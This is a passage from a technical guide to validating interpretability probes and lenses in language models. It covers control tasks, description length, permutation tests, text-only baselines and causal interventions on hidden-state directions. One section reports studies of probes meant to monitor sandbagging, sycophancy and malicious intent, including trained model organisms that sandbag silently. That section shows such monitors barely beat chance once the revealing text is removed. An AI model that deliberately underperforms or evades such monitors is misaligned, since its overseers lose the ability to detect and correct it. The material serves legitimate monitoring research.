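With 200 tokens per prompt and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is about 6.4.

A bootstrap over prompts also treats the trained models as fixed, so it estimates how much the result would vary with new prompts but not with new training runs. For their main results, Yang and colleagues trained three pairs of models at each size and treated the training runs as the independent units. This is the right choice for a claim about a kind of training, but three runs give little precision. With three runs, the 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with about 0.7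 for ten runs.

#### Agreement between ranked lists

The share of prompts on which two readouts have the same top token is easy to understand, but it exaggerates small differences. If one lens scores "London" at 12.1 and "伦敦" at 12.0, and another reverses those scores, the top tokens differ although the readouts are almost identical. The overlap between the readouts' top ten tokens is less sensitive to such near ties. A rank correlation over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects the order of the many thousands of tokens that rank low in both readouts. For a specific hypothesis, the best measure is usually the change in rank of a few words chosen in advance.

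The rules for matching tokens affect all of these measures. "London" with and without a leading space are different tokens in most vocabularies. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged tokens that differed only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural endings. They also dropped digits and other scripts, which left 72,558 entries. Dropping other scripts was reasonable for their English backdoors, but it would have hidden the effect He and colleagues found.

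To combine layers, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each token a score of 1/(60 + rank) in every layer and added up the scores. Over their 24 layers, a token that always ranks 11th gets 24/71, or 0.34, while a token that ranks first in one layer and very low in the rest gets about 0.02. The sum favors tokens that rank high in many layers, even if they are irrelevant. For the whale backdoor, whale-related words had a median rank across layers of 7 with the Jacobian lens and 48 with the logit lens. In the combined list, however, they ranked 43rd with the Jacobian lens and 28th with the logit lens, because the Jacobian lens also ranked the same irrelevant words highly in many layers.

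#### Cosine similarity between directions

Cosine similarity treats every entry of a hidden state as equally important, although some vary far more than others. Suppose that hidden states have two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, so they appear to be near opposites. But the first entry determines almost all of both scores, and the correlation between the scores is 0.995. That correlation takes the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states into account:

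correlation of scores = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Two readouts can also have high cosine similarity but produce different outputs. This happened with the logit and tuned lenses in early layers, where the tuned lens's offset made their outputs differ. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine similarity between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens rose from near zero to about 0.7 between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, but their top tokens still rarely matched. It is therefore better to compare two readouts by their outputs on the same hidden states and use cosine similarity as a supplement.

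The variation between refits sets the noise floor for any measure. If two refits on the old model disagree on 8% of top tokens, a 10% disagreement between the old and new models is weak evidence of change. Rounding differences between runs also raise the noise floor.

### Probe stability across seeds

A logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty has one best solution. If training runs to convergence, changing a random seed that affects only the starting point or the order of the examples should therefore change the result only by rounding error. Seeds matter more when they also determine which examples the probe is trained on, for example by splitting the data or discarding examples to balance the classes. They can also matter for probes without a unique solution, such as attention probes and small neural networks.

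Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe, and the weights varied more between versions than the patterns did. This gives some idea of how the training sample affects a probe, but any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate questions would probably differ more. Two probes with different directions can still give nearly the same scores. A probe's builder can test its stability by training it on several separate samples of questions and counting how often the verdicts differ on the same test set.

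Learned dictionaries depend much more on the seed because their training has many possible solutions. He et al. trained three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B with different seeds and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in another dictionary. The average similarity between matched directions was only 0.31 to 0.34, or 0.52 to 0.55 with smaller dictionaries. The groups of words the features picked out were more stable. For contrasts such as "bug" versus "insect", a third dictionary recovered 72–75% of the words that the other two agreed on, compared with 43–49% for a method that looked for similar rows in the unembedding matrix. The feature shared by "London" and "伦敦" is therefore evidence that the two readouts overlap, but another seed might divide the same overlap among several features.

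## Control experiments for a probe's accuracy

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the last token of each prompt to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe classified every held-out question correctly, and none of 5,000 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well.

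But every deductive question came from LogiQA, so "deductive" and "from LogiQA" were the same label. LogiQA questions come with a passage, ARC questions are about science, and αNLI questions have two answer options instead of four. The probe could have used any of these obvious differences between the benchmarks.

In one of several controls, Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, so that every question had four options. The probe was still nearly perfect, so it could use differences other than the number of options. A classifier that saw only the number of options got 33.3%. This is puzzling, because it could have identified every αNLI question from that number and reached about 67% overall by guessing on the rest.

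In one study's main control, the researchers used regression to predict each hidden state from the question's benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's reply. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, and they concluded that format entirely explained the separation.

This control would have given almost the same result whatever the model represented, even if it had a perfect linear representation of deduction. Because the benchmark is the label, subtracting each benchmark's average leaves all three classes with the same mean. The gradient of the logistic loss at w = 0 depends only on differences between class means, so it is zero. Since the loss is convex, no other weights do better. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal and suggest leaving the benchmark out of it,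 but they have not tried this.

The study therefore shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning types, though the model may still have them. A steering test was also inconclusive. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the probe study's direction, but the test used at most 15 questions and could have missed a real effect.

No analysis can separate two labels that always coincide, so researchers need to collect different data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (ICLR 2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested. It used a 2×2 set of datasets and rewritten prompts to partly separate a prompt's format from its purpose. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

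### Random labels for each word

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, even if the model has not learned it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word in a sentence.

The control task assigns one random tag to each word in the vocabulary. If "spider" gets the tag "preposition", every "spider" in the training and test data counts as a preposition. The model can't have learned these tags from language, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence would not measure this ability, because no pattern would carry over to the test data.

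Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

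The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that ability while barely reducing accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't help, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. With two hidden layers, it reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

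The control measures how much the probe could memorise, but a probe that can memorise tags may still have learned the real ones in another way. A selectivity of 26 therefore does not mean that 26 points of accuracy come from the model and the rest from the probe.

### When the hidden states help with the random task

Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by giving a control task to GPT-2 and to a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They compared a linear probe, a small neural network, and a learned prompt, a series of trained vectors placed before the text so that the model itself outputs the label.

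| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

All three methods predicted the random tags much less accurately from the random network than from trained GPT-2, so their accuracy on this task did not come from the probe alone. Training made the random tags easier to predict from GPT-2's hidden states, probably by making words easier to tell apart.

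The two kinds of control also rank the methods differently. The learned prompt has the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, so the prompt seems to learn the least on its own. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the hidden states, so a low value is a reason to run further tests but doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself.

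Pimentel and colleagues object on more basic grounds that, in information theory, extracting a property from a representation and learning to predict it are the same thing, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available. Their own control changes the representation instead of the labels, keeping only the word's identity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent, provided that the control is random. Pimentel and colleagues are right if the aim is to measure how much information is present, but how much computation the probe does still matters if the aim is to find out what the model has already computed.

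### Measuring description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that work directly. Suppose that two people have the same hidden states, but only one has the labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until they reach the end:

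description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1, given their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, take eight yes-or-no labels in blocks of two, two and four. Encoding the first block requires 2 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks add 0.64 and 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.94. If another probe learns nothing from the first block, gives 0.5 in the second, and reaches 0.95 in the third, its total is 4.30 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed more examples to get there.

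Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

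On the first layer, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to describe. On the starting vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity is negative. The real tags still have a much shorter description because the probe learns them from fewer examples.

Measuring description length requires only an ordinary probe, retrained on growing portions of the data. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the portion each time. They also tried a version that instead counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and reached the same conclusions. Across ten probe designs, description length was more stable than accuracy.

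Description length does not fully answer the objection from *Probing via Prompting*, because the description length of the random task also depends on the hidden states, more than doubling from the starting vectors to the second layer. Description length also doesn't distinguish a property from a shortcut. The three benchmarks in the Qwen3-14B study are easy to tell apart, so their labels would probably have a very short description.

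### Controls matched to a shortcut

A researcher can test whether a probe relies on a shortcut by building a control that keeps the shortcut and randomises everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for their probes on written reasoning, which predict whether a hidden state is "recovering". A state is recovering if the model answers correctly when that state is patched into a run that must answer immediately.

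Each patch replaces the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt with a state from the same layer. The model always outputs its most probable token, so only the replacement can change the answer.

The labels are objective but not easy to interpret. With the unmodified prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of questions correctly on average, but only 17% of replacements led to a correct answer. A "failed" state might therefore lack the answer, or the replacement might just have disrupted the run. A replacement can also lead to the correct answer by chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 46% of replacements succeeded on tasks with two possible answers, compared with 22% on the other tasks, and the probes were weaker on the two-answer tasks.

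The probe can use position as a shortcut here, because states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. Suppose 30% of states in the first half recover the answer, compared with 10% in the second half. A probe that detects only which half a state came from would then have an AUROC of 0.66.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe. They trained the first on a random label for each position, which measures how well a probe can identify positions. They trained the second on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. Shuffling preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions are labelled as successes, so this probe can predict labels only from the success rate at each position.

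| Labels | Mean AUROC, Llama | Mean AUROC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity against the within-position control averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for every combination of task and model. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. Selectivity was again lowest for causal judgement in Qwen, at 0.042.

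This control doesn't test for shortcuts based on the question as a whole. If easy questions have many recovering states and hard questions have few, a probe could score well by identifying easy questions. Testing for that would require another control that shuffles the labels among the states within each question, which preserves each question's success rate.

### The text-only baseline

The most common shortcut is to rely on evidence in the text itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML 2026, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. In many such experiments, a system prompt tells the model how to behave, or the model mentions the behaviour in its written reasoning. When the researchers filtered out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

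They also trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe was therefore barely better than chance when the text didn't reveal the behaviour, which is when a monitor would be most valuable. Part of the gap could also come from differences between the trained models and the prompted ones, since a model might represent trained sandbagging differently from sandbagging on request.

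*The Illusion of Intent*, from the same conference, removed highly predictive words from prompts used to test probes for malicious intent, and AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Probes with no information would score 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probes still separated the two classes but ranked them in the wrong order. The paper instead interprets the drop as a collapse. Removing the words may have caused the probes to score the malicious prompts as unusually harmless. The result is good evidence that the probes depended on those words, but not that the hidden states contained no other information about intent.

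In Hewitt and Liang's control task, even a linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, which it could do only by recognising individual words in the hidden states. A probe may therefore be able to learn anything that follows from the words, even if the model has only encoded the words themselves. If a classifier with no access to the model gets 85% by counting words and a probe gets 90%, only the extra 5 points could be evidence of something the model computed.

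*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this a formal rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the most common class and a text classifier:

added by the hidden state = best probe accuracy − strongest baseline accuracy

The comparison is fair only if the probe's layer was chosen on separate data.

The usual text classifier is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs and give more weight to words that appear in few texts. How far probes beat it varies a lot:

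- *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classified descriptions by which of ten emotions they expressed. The probe got 63.6%, which sounds impressive next to a chance level of 10%. But TF-IDF got 54.6%, and a probe on the model's starting vectors got 54.5%, so the words alone account for about five-sixths of the improvement over chance.
- *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF on the model's replies had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B. The probes were better by only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were better by 0.03 to 0.08.
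- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a much larger gap for sentiment, where a probe transferred between models had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF. Phrases such as "not bad" explain much of this, because a classifier that counts words cannot work out how they combine.

A weak baseline makes any probe look good. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.904 when given about 5,000 labelled examples, but only 0.836 with 500. Several kinds of text classifier are also worth trying. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared classifiers based on words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters, and prompt length, and used the character-based one as the baseline because it did best. The text classifier should also be given all the text that the model had processed when it produced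 the hidden state. If the probe is applied at the end of a reply, a baseline given only the prompt is too weak.

### Permutation tests

A high score can also be luck, especially with a small test set. A permutation test estimates how likely this is by shuffling the training labels, refitting the probe and testing it again, many times. If k of N shuffled probes match or beat the real one, then

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

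Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the hidden states of eight open models while they ran and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. Ferrara then trained linear probes to detect the alteration in two of the models, to find out whether it left a trace that a model could have reported. Running 96 prompts with and without the alteration gave 144 training and 48 test examples. The probe classified 46 of the 48 test examples correctly in Qwen2.5-7B and 36 in Mistral-7B.

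Ferrara then refitted each probe 200 times with shuffled labels. The accuracy of the shuffled probes had a standard deviation of about 7 points, the same as for the percentage of heads in 48 coin flips. Five percent of the shuffled probes reached 62.5% or more, so an accuracy of 62% would have been weak evidence. None matched the real probes' accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005, for each.

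Ferrara also reports a mistake in the study's pass criterion. The software compared the most extreme shuffled score with a fixed limit of 10 points above or below chance. But the largest deviation from chance tends to grow with the number of shuffles. In the two models, it rose from 12.5 and 10.4 points after five shuffles to 22.9 and 20.8 after 200. The criterion therefore became harder to pass as more shuffles improved the estimate. The correct test compares the real score with a high percentile of the shuffled scores.

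Hidden states from the same question don't count as independent examples, either for confidence intervals or for a control that shuffles the labels. If all the states from a question have the same label, the control should shuffle labels between questions, so that those states still share one label.

A permutation test checks whether a probe's accuracy could be due to chance, but it does not rule out confounds. In the Qwen3-14B study, shuffling the labels broke their connection with both reasoning type and benchmark format. The real probe therefore passed with p < 0.0002, even though its accuracy could have come from either one.

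### Untrained networks

A probe on a network with random weights shows how much of a probe's score comes from the architecture, the input and the probe itself. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) calls the score on such a network a practical floor for probing, but that score depends on which weights are random.

Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe still got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and their linear probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The studies used different models and probes, but the choice of baseline probably explains much of the contrast. Hewitt and Liang were testing what the upper layers add to already good word vectors. It is much easier to demonstrate a benefit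 from the whole of training, which is what Li and colleagues tested.

A trained network can differ from an untrained one even when probes on the two are about equally accurate. The probe on ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the one on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words and more on something the model had learned about grammar.

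### Positive controls

The other controls guard against misleadingly high scores, but low scores can also mislead. A positive control runs the whole procedure on a case where the probe should succeed. For example, it would have caught the duplicated start-of-text marker that reduced one Mistral probe's accuracy to chance.

Ferrara needed such a control because the models' answers did not distinguish altered runs from normal ones, and faulty scoring could have caused this negative result. Ferrara therefore fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report this kind of alteration, using 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 new ones. The fine-tuned model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 normal runs, so the procedure can register correct reports.

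With no errors in 100 trials, the true error rate is probably below 3%, but such an easy case is little evidence of whether the procedure would detect a faint signal. Ferrara relied on the amount of data for sensitivity to faint signals. Across 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the original models, the AUROC of their answers was about 0.5007, and any advantage over chance was below 0.0015 according to a statistical test. A study with less data would need weaker positive controls, such as a model trained for only a few steps, to measure how small an effect it could detect.

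### Which control detects which error

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information, which takes an intervention. They address the earlier question of what a probe's accuracy is evidence of, and each one detects a different error:

| Control | Error it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe is flexible enough to memorise the task | Shortcuts other than word identity |
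| Description length | The probe needs many examples or a complex rule to reach its accuracy | Shortcuts that are easy to learn |
| Same format and source in every class | The probe detects which dataset an example came from | Differences in content that remain between the classes |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The probe uses position to predict the label | Shortcuts that belong to a whole question |
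| Text-only classifier | The words alone are enough to predict the label | Patterns in the text that the classifier is too weak to learn |
| Removing revealing tokens | The probe depends on text that states the behaviour | Subtler clues in the remaining text |
| Permutation test | The score is luck | Any confound between the label and something else |
| Untrained network | The architecture, input and probe produce the score without training | Shortcuts that only a trained network makes easy to read |
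| Grouped split | The probe recognises test examples from related training examples | Shortcuts shared by all the groups |
| Positive control | A fault in the procedure hides a real signal | Signals much weaker than the planted one |

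## Intervening on the direction a readout uses

A probe can pass every accuracy test even if the model never uses the property it detects. The weights of later layers determine which directions in the hidden state affect the output. Suppose hidden states have two entries, both 1 when a prompt implies a spider and 0 otherwise. A probe on either entry is perfectly accurate, but if the later layers multiply the first entry by 5 and the second by 0, only the first affects the answer. To find out which entry matters, a researcher has to change the hidden state and let the model continue. The researcher can remove the readout's direction, add more of it, or replace it with another.

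### Removing a direction

Plain ablation sets the part of a hidden state along a direction to zero, but zero may be an unusual value. If h·v lies between 8 and 12 on almost every text, the later layers have never had to handle a zero there, and the output may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation substitutes the average. If v has length 1 and m is the average of h·v over a dataset, then

h′ = h − (h·v − m) v

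In this example m is about 10, so every text ends up with a typical value that no longer depends on its content.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, erases a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's predictions change. Erasing a property can take more than one removal. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, iterative nullspace projection, which removes, one after another, the directions that linear classifiers use.

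The earlier example of a discriminant direction shows why removal may need to be repeated. The best probe had weights (1, −0.8) and an accuracy of about 80%. Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular one, (0.8, 1). The classes still differ along it, so a new probe gets about 59%. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), instead reduces any new linear probe to 50%. Ablating a probe's weight vector therefore always disables that probe, but may leave some of the same information available to the model.

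The usual control, removing a random direction, is often too weak because it changes the hidden state very little. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries and a length of 100, its component along a random direction is typically about 1.6. Its component along the readout's direction might be 20, so removing that component moves the state more than ten times as far. A fairer control moves the state by 20 along a random direction.

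### Adding or exchanging a direction

Steering, h′ = h + αv, tests whether adding a direction v to the hidden state h is enough to change the output. It needs a control vector of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. A random vector controls for the size of the push. The direction for another concept is a stricter control, since it is more likely than a random vector to affect the output.

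An exchange replaces one concept with another and leaves everything else alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this formula for a source direction v_s and a target direction v_t:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The matrix V has columns v_s and v_t. Multiplying h by the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the coordinates c, which are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best reproduce h. Applying σ swaps the two amounts.

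For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0) stand for "spider", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and h = (3, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are 2.4 and 1, because

2.4 v_s + 1 v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (3, 0.8, 5)

Swapping them gives

h′ = 1 v_s + 2.4 v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (2.44, 1.92, 5)

The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there. Plain dot products would have given 3 for "spider" and 2.44 for "ant", because the two directions overlap, so each score includes part of the other concept.

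When the two vectors have the same length, as here, the exchange is a reflection, so it also preserves the length of the hidden state. Doubling the change, as the Anthropic team did in some tests, does not preserve that length. The coordinates become −0.4 and 3.8, and the model may never produce a negative "spider" coordinate without intervention.

The exchange also needs controls, such as swapping in an unrelated concept or exchanging random directions of the same size. Its main advantage is that it predicts a particular answer. Random damage to a hidden state might stop the model from answering that the animal has eight legs, but it is unlikely to change the answer to six.

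### Tests of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues used removal to find out whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They defined a direction's influence on a function f, which can be either the lens or the rest of the model, as

influence of v on f = average of KL( f(h) ‖ f(h with v mean-ablated) )

Causal basis extraction searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues ran the search on 131,072 tokens of text, then ablated each direction in the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

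Two functions can depend on the same direction in opposite ways, so they also compared how the outputs changed. The stimulus is the change in the lens's output after an intervention, and the response is the change in the model's output. Let s and r be the changes in each token's log probability, after subtracting the weighted average change. Then

alignment = Σ p s r / √(Σ p s² · Σ p r²)

where the sums run over all tokens and p is the model's original probability for each token, which keeps rare tokens from dominating. Suppose there are three equally likely tokens and the lens's log probabilities change by (1, −1, 0). If the model's change by (0.5, −0.5, 0), the alignment is 1. If they change by (0, −1, 1), it is 0.5.

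For this test, Belrose and colleagues used resampling ablation, which replaces a hidden state's components along chosen directions with those from a different text chosen at random. They did this for the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M. Alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Both results are good evidence that the tuned lens responds to directions the model depends on, but they don't show that the words it outputs describe the model's intermediate steps. A lens that turned "spider" into "eight" before the model did could still have high influence and alignment scores, because removing the "spider" direction would lower the probability of "eight" in both the lens's output and the model's.

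### Tests of the Jacobian lens

The Anthropic team compared the lenses by intervening on each lens's directions for known intermediate steps. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. In models of three sizes, swapping directions also changed the answer to the predicted one more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two lenses.

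#### Which part of a concept has the effect

In another experiment, the team asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They then replaced the model's choice with another item from the category that was not among its ten most likely answers. When they used the lens's own vectors to make the swap, the new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

The team also tested whether other representations of a concept would work as well. They recorded hidden states on prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a sum of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens-vector part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but exchanging it succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for exchanging the remainder.

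These percentages compare changes that the team rescaled to the same length. Before rescaling, the lens part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the lens part has far more effect per unit of length, but not that it has most of the effect in an ordinary run. Part of this result follows from the lens's definition, since its directions are the ones that make the model more likely to say a word.

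The remainder's small effect disappeared when the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network. They infer that the remainder works by causing later layers to write the concept into the lens's directions. But they also held the coordinates fixed in the last layers, where the lens's direction for a word is close to the direction that makes the model output that word, so this would have blocked almost any route to naming the new item.

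A version with 90 two-step questions avoids this problem because the model never says the intermediate concept. The team built a probe for each intermediate concept and split it in the same way:

| What the team exchanged | Trials on which the predicted answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The lens's vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part of each probe made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder of each probe | 28% |
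| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

This is the better evidence that the lens finds directions the model computes with. The remainder still worked on more than a quarter of trials, and the clamp removed most of that effect without directly blocking the answer. Later layers therefore seem able to rebuild a concept in the lens's directions from information stored elsewhere.

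#### Where exchanges work and fail

If a direction represents "France", the same exchange should change the answers to many questions about France. Replacing the "France" direction with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked on 42 of 48 trials for countries but on none of the 48 for numbers at normal strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the exchange, so there was little to replace.

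Directions can also represent a plan. The model continued "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the team replaced the "fight" direction with the "light" direction before the model wrote the second line, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme had affected an earlier word.

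The effect of a direction also depends on the layer. The team gave the model 63 descriptions that each implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name either that concept or a different one. Ablating the concept's direction at 75–92% of the network's depth made the model less likely to name the concept under both instructions. Ablating it at 38–54% barely affected how often the model named the concept when asked to, but made the model roughly five times as likely to name it when asked for a different one. An equally large change along the direction of another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. The model apparently needs the earlier representation to avoid naming the concept.

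#### Removing many directions at once

The team also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

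### A decodable answer that the model does not give

A probe sometimes finds the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions set in worlds that contradict common sense, for example one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on commonsense questions reached at least 96.9% accuracy on 80 of these items in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

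These numbers don't fully establish what the probe detects. Its training pairs asked whether one thing causes another and then reversed the question, so the probe may partly detect the order in which the question names the two things. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format. They also report that a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on others.

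In their projection test, they removed the main direction along which the hidden states of paired commonsense questions differed at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the two questions of each pair. Across 30 pairs, removing this direction reduced the divergence by 96.3%. Removing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and LEACE, a method for erasing all linear information about a label, reduced it by 21.6%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

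Ding and Zhang conclude that the direction is part of how the model compares the two questions. But they also describe layer 27 as the model's last block, so little remains after it except the unembedding. Removing the main difference between two hidden states there makes them nearly identical, so their outputs are nearly identical too. This would happen for any property that separated the pairs, including word order. The test therefore shows that most of the difference in output passes through one direction at the end of the network, but not that the direction represents causation.

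In the swap test, they replaced each hidden state's coordinate along this direction with a value typical of commonsense questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the direction doesn't control the answer:

- The typical values for the two kinds of question differed by only about half a standard deviation, so the basic swap was small. A larger push, to two standard deviations above the commonsense mean, also had no clear effect.
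- With 80 items, the margin of error was about 11 points. Ding and Zhang therefore call the result a "finite-power null".
- Accuracy was the wrong measure. The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the items, so a push that turned every answer into "yes" would have changed accuracy from 50% to 47.5%. The share of "yes" answers is more informative, and it rose only from 67.5% to 71.3% even with the larger push.

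Ding and Zhang also replaced the whole hidden state at the last token of 42 wrongly answered questions with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for a state from another, randomly chosen question and 19% for an average difference vector. They infer that the full state carries enough information to correct the answer. However, if they replaced the output of the last block, the model would repeat the other question's answer, and 57% would be the share of pairs whose correct answers happened to match. Replacing the state at a middle layer would be a better test.

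Changing the question gives better evidence that the model can use the information. When Qwen2.5-7B chose between two arrows pointing in opposite causal directions, it was right 98.8% of the time. The correct arrow seems to have always been option A, but a general preference for A is unlikely to explain the result, because the model scored below 40% when "yes" and "no" were options A and B.

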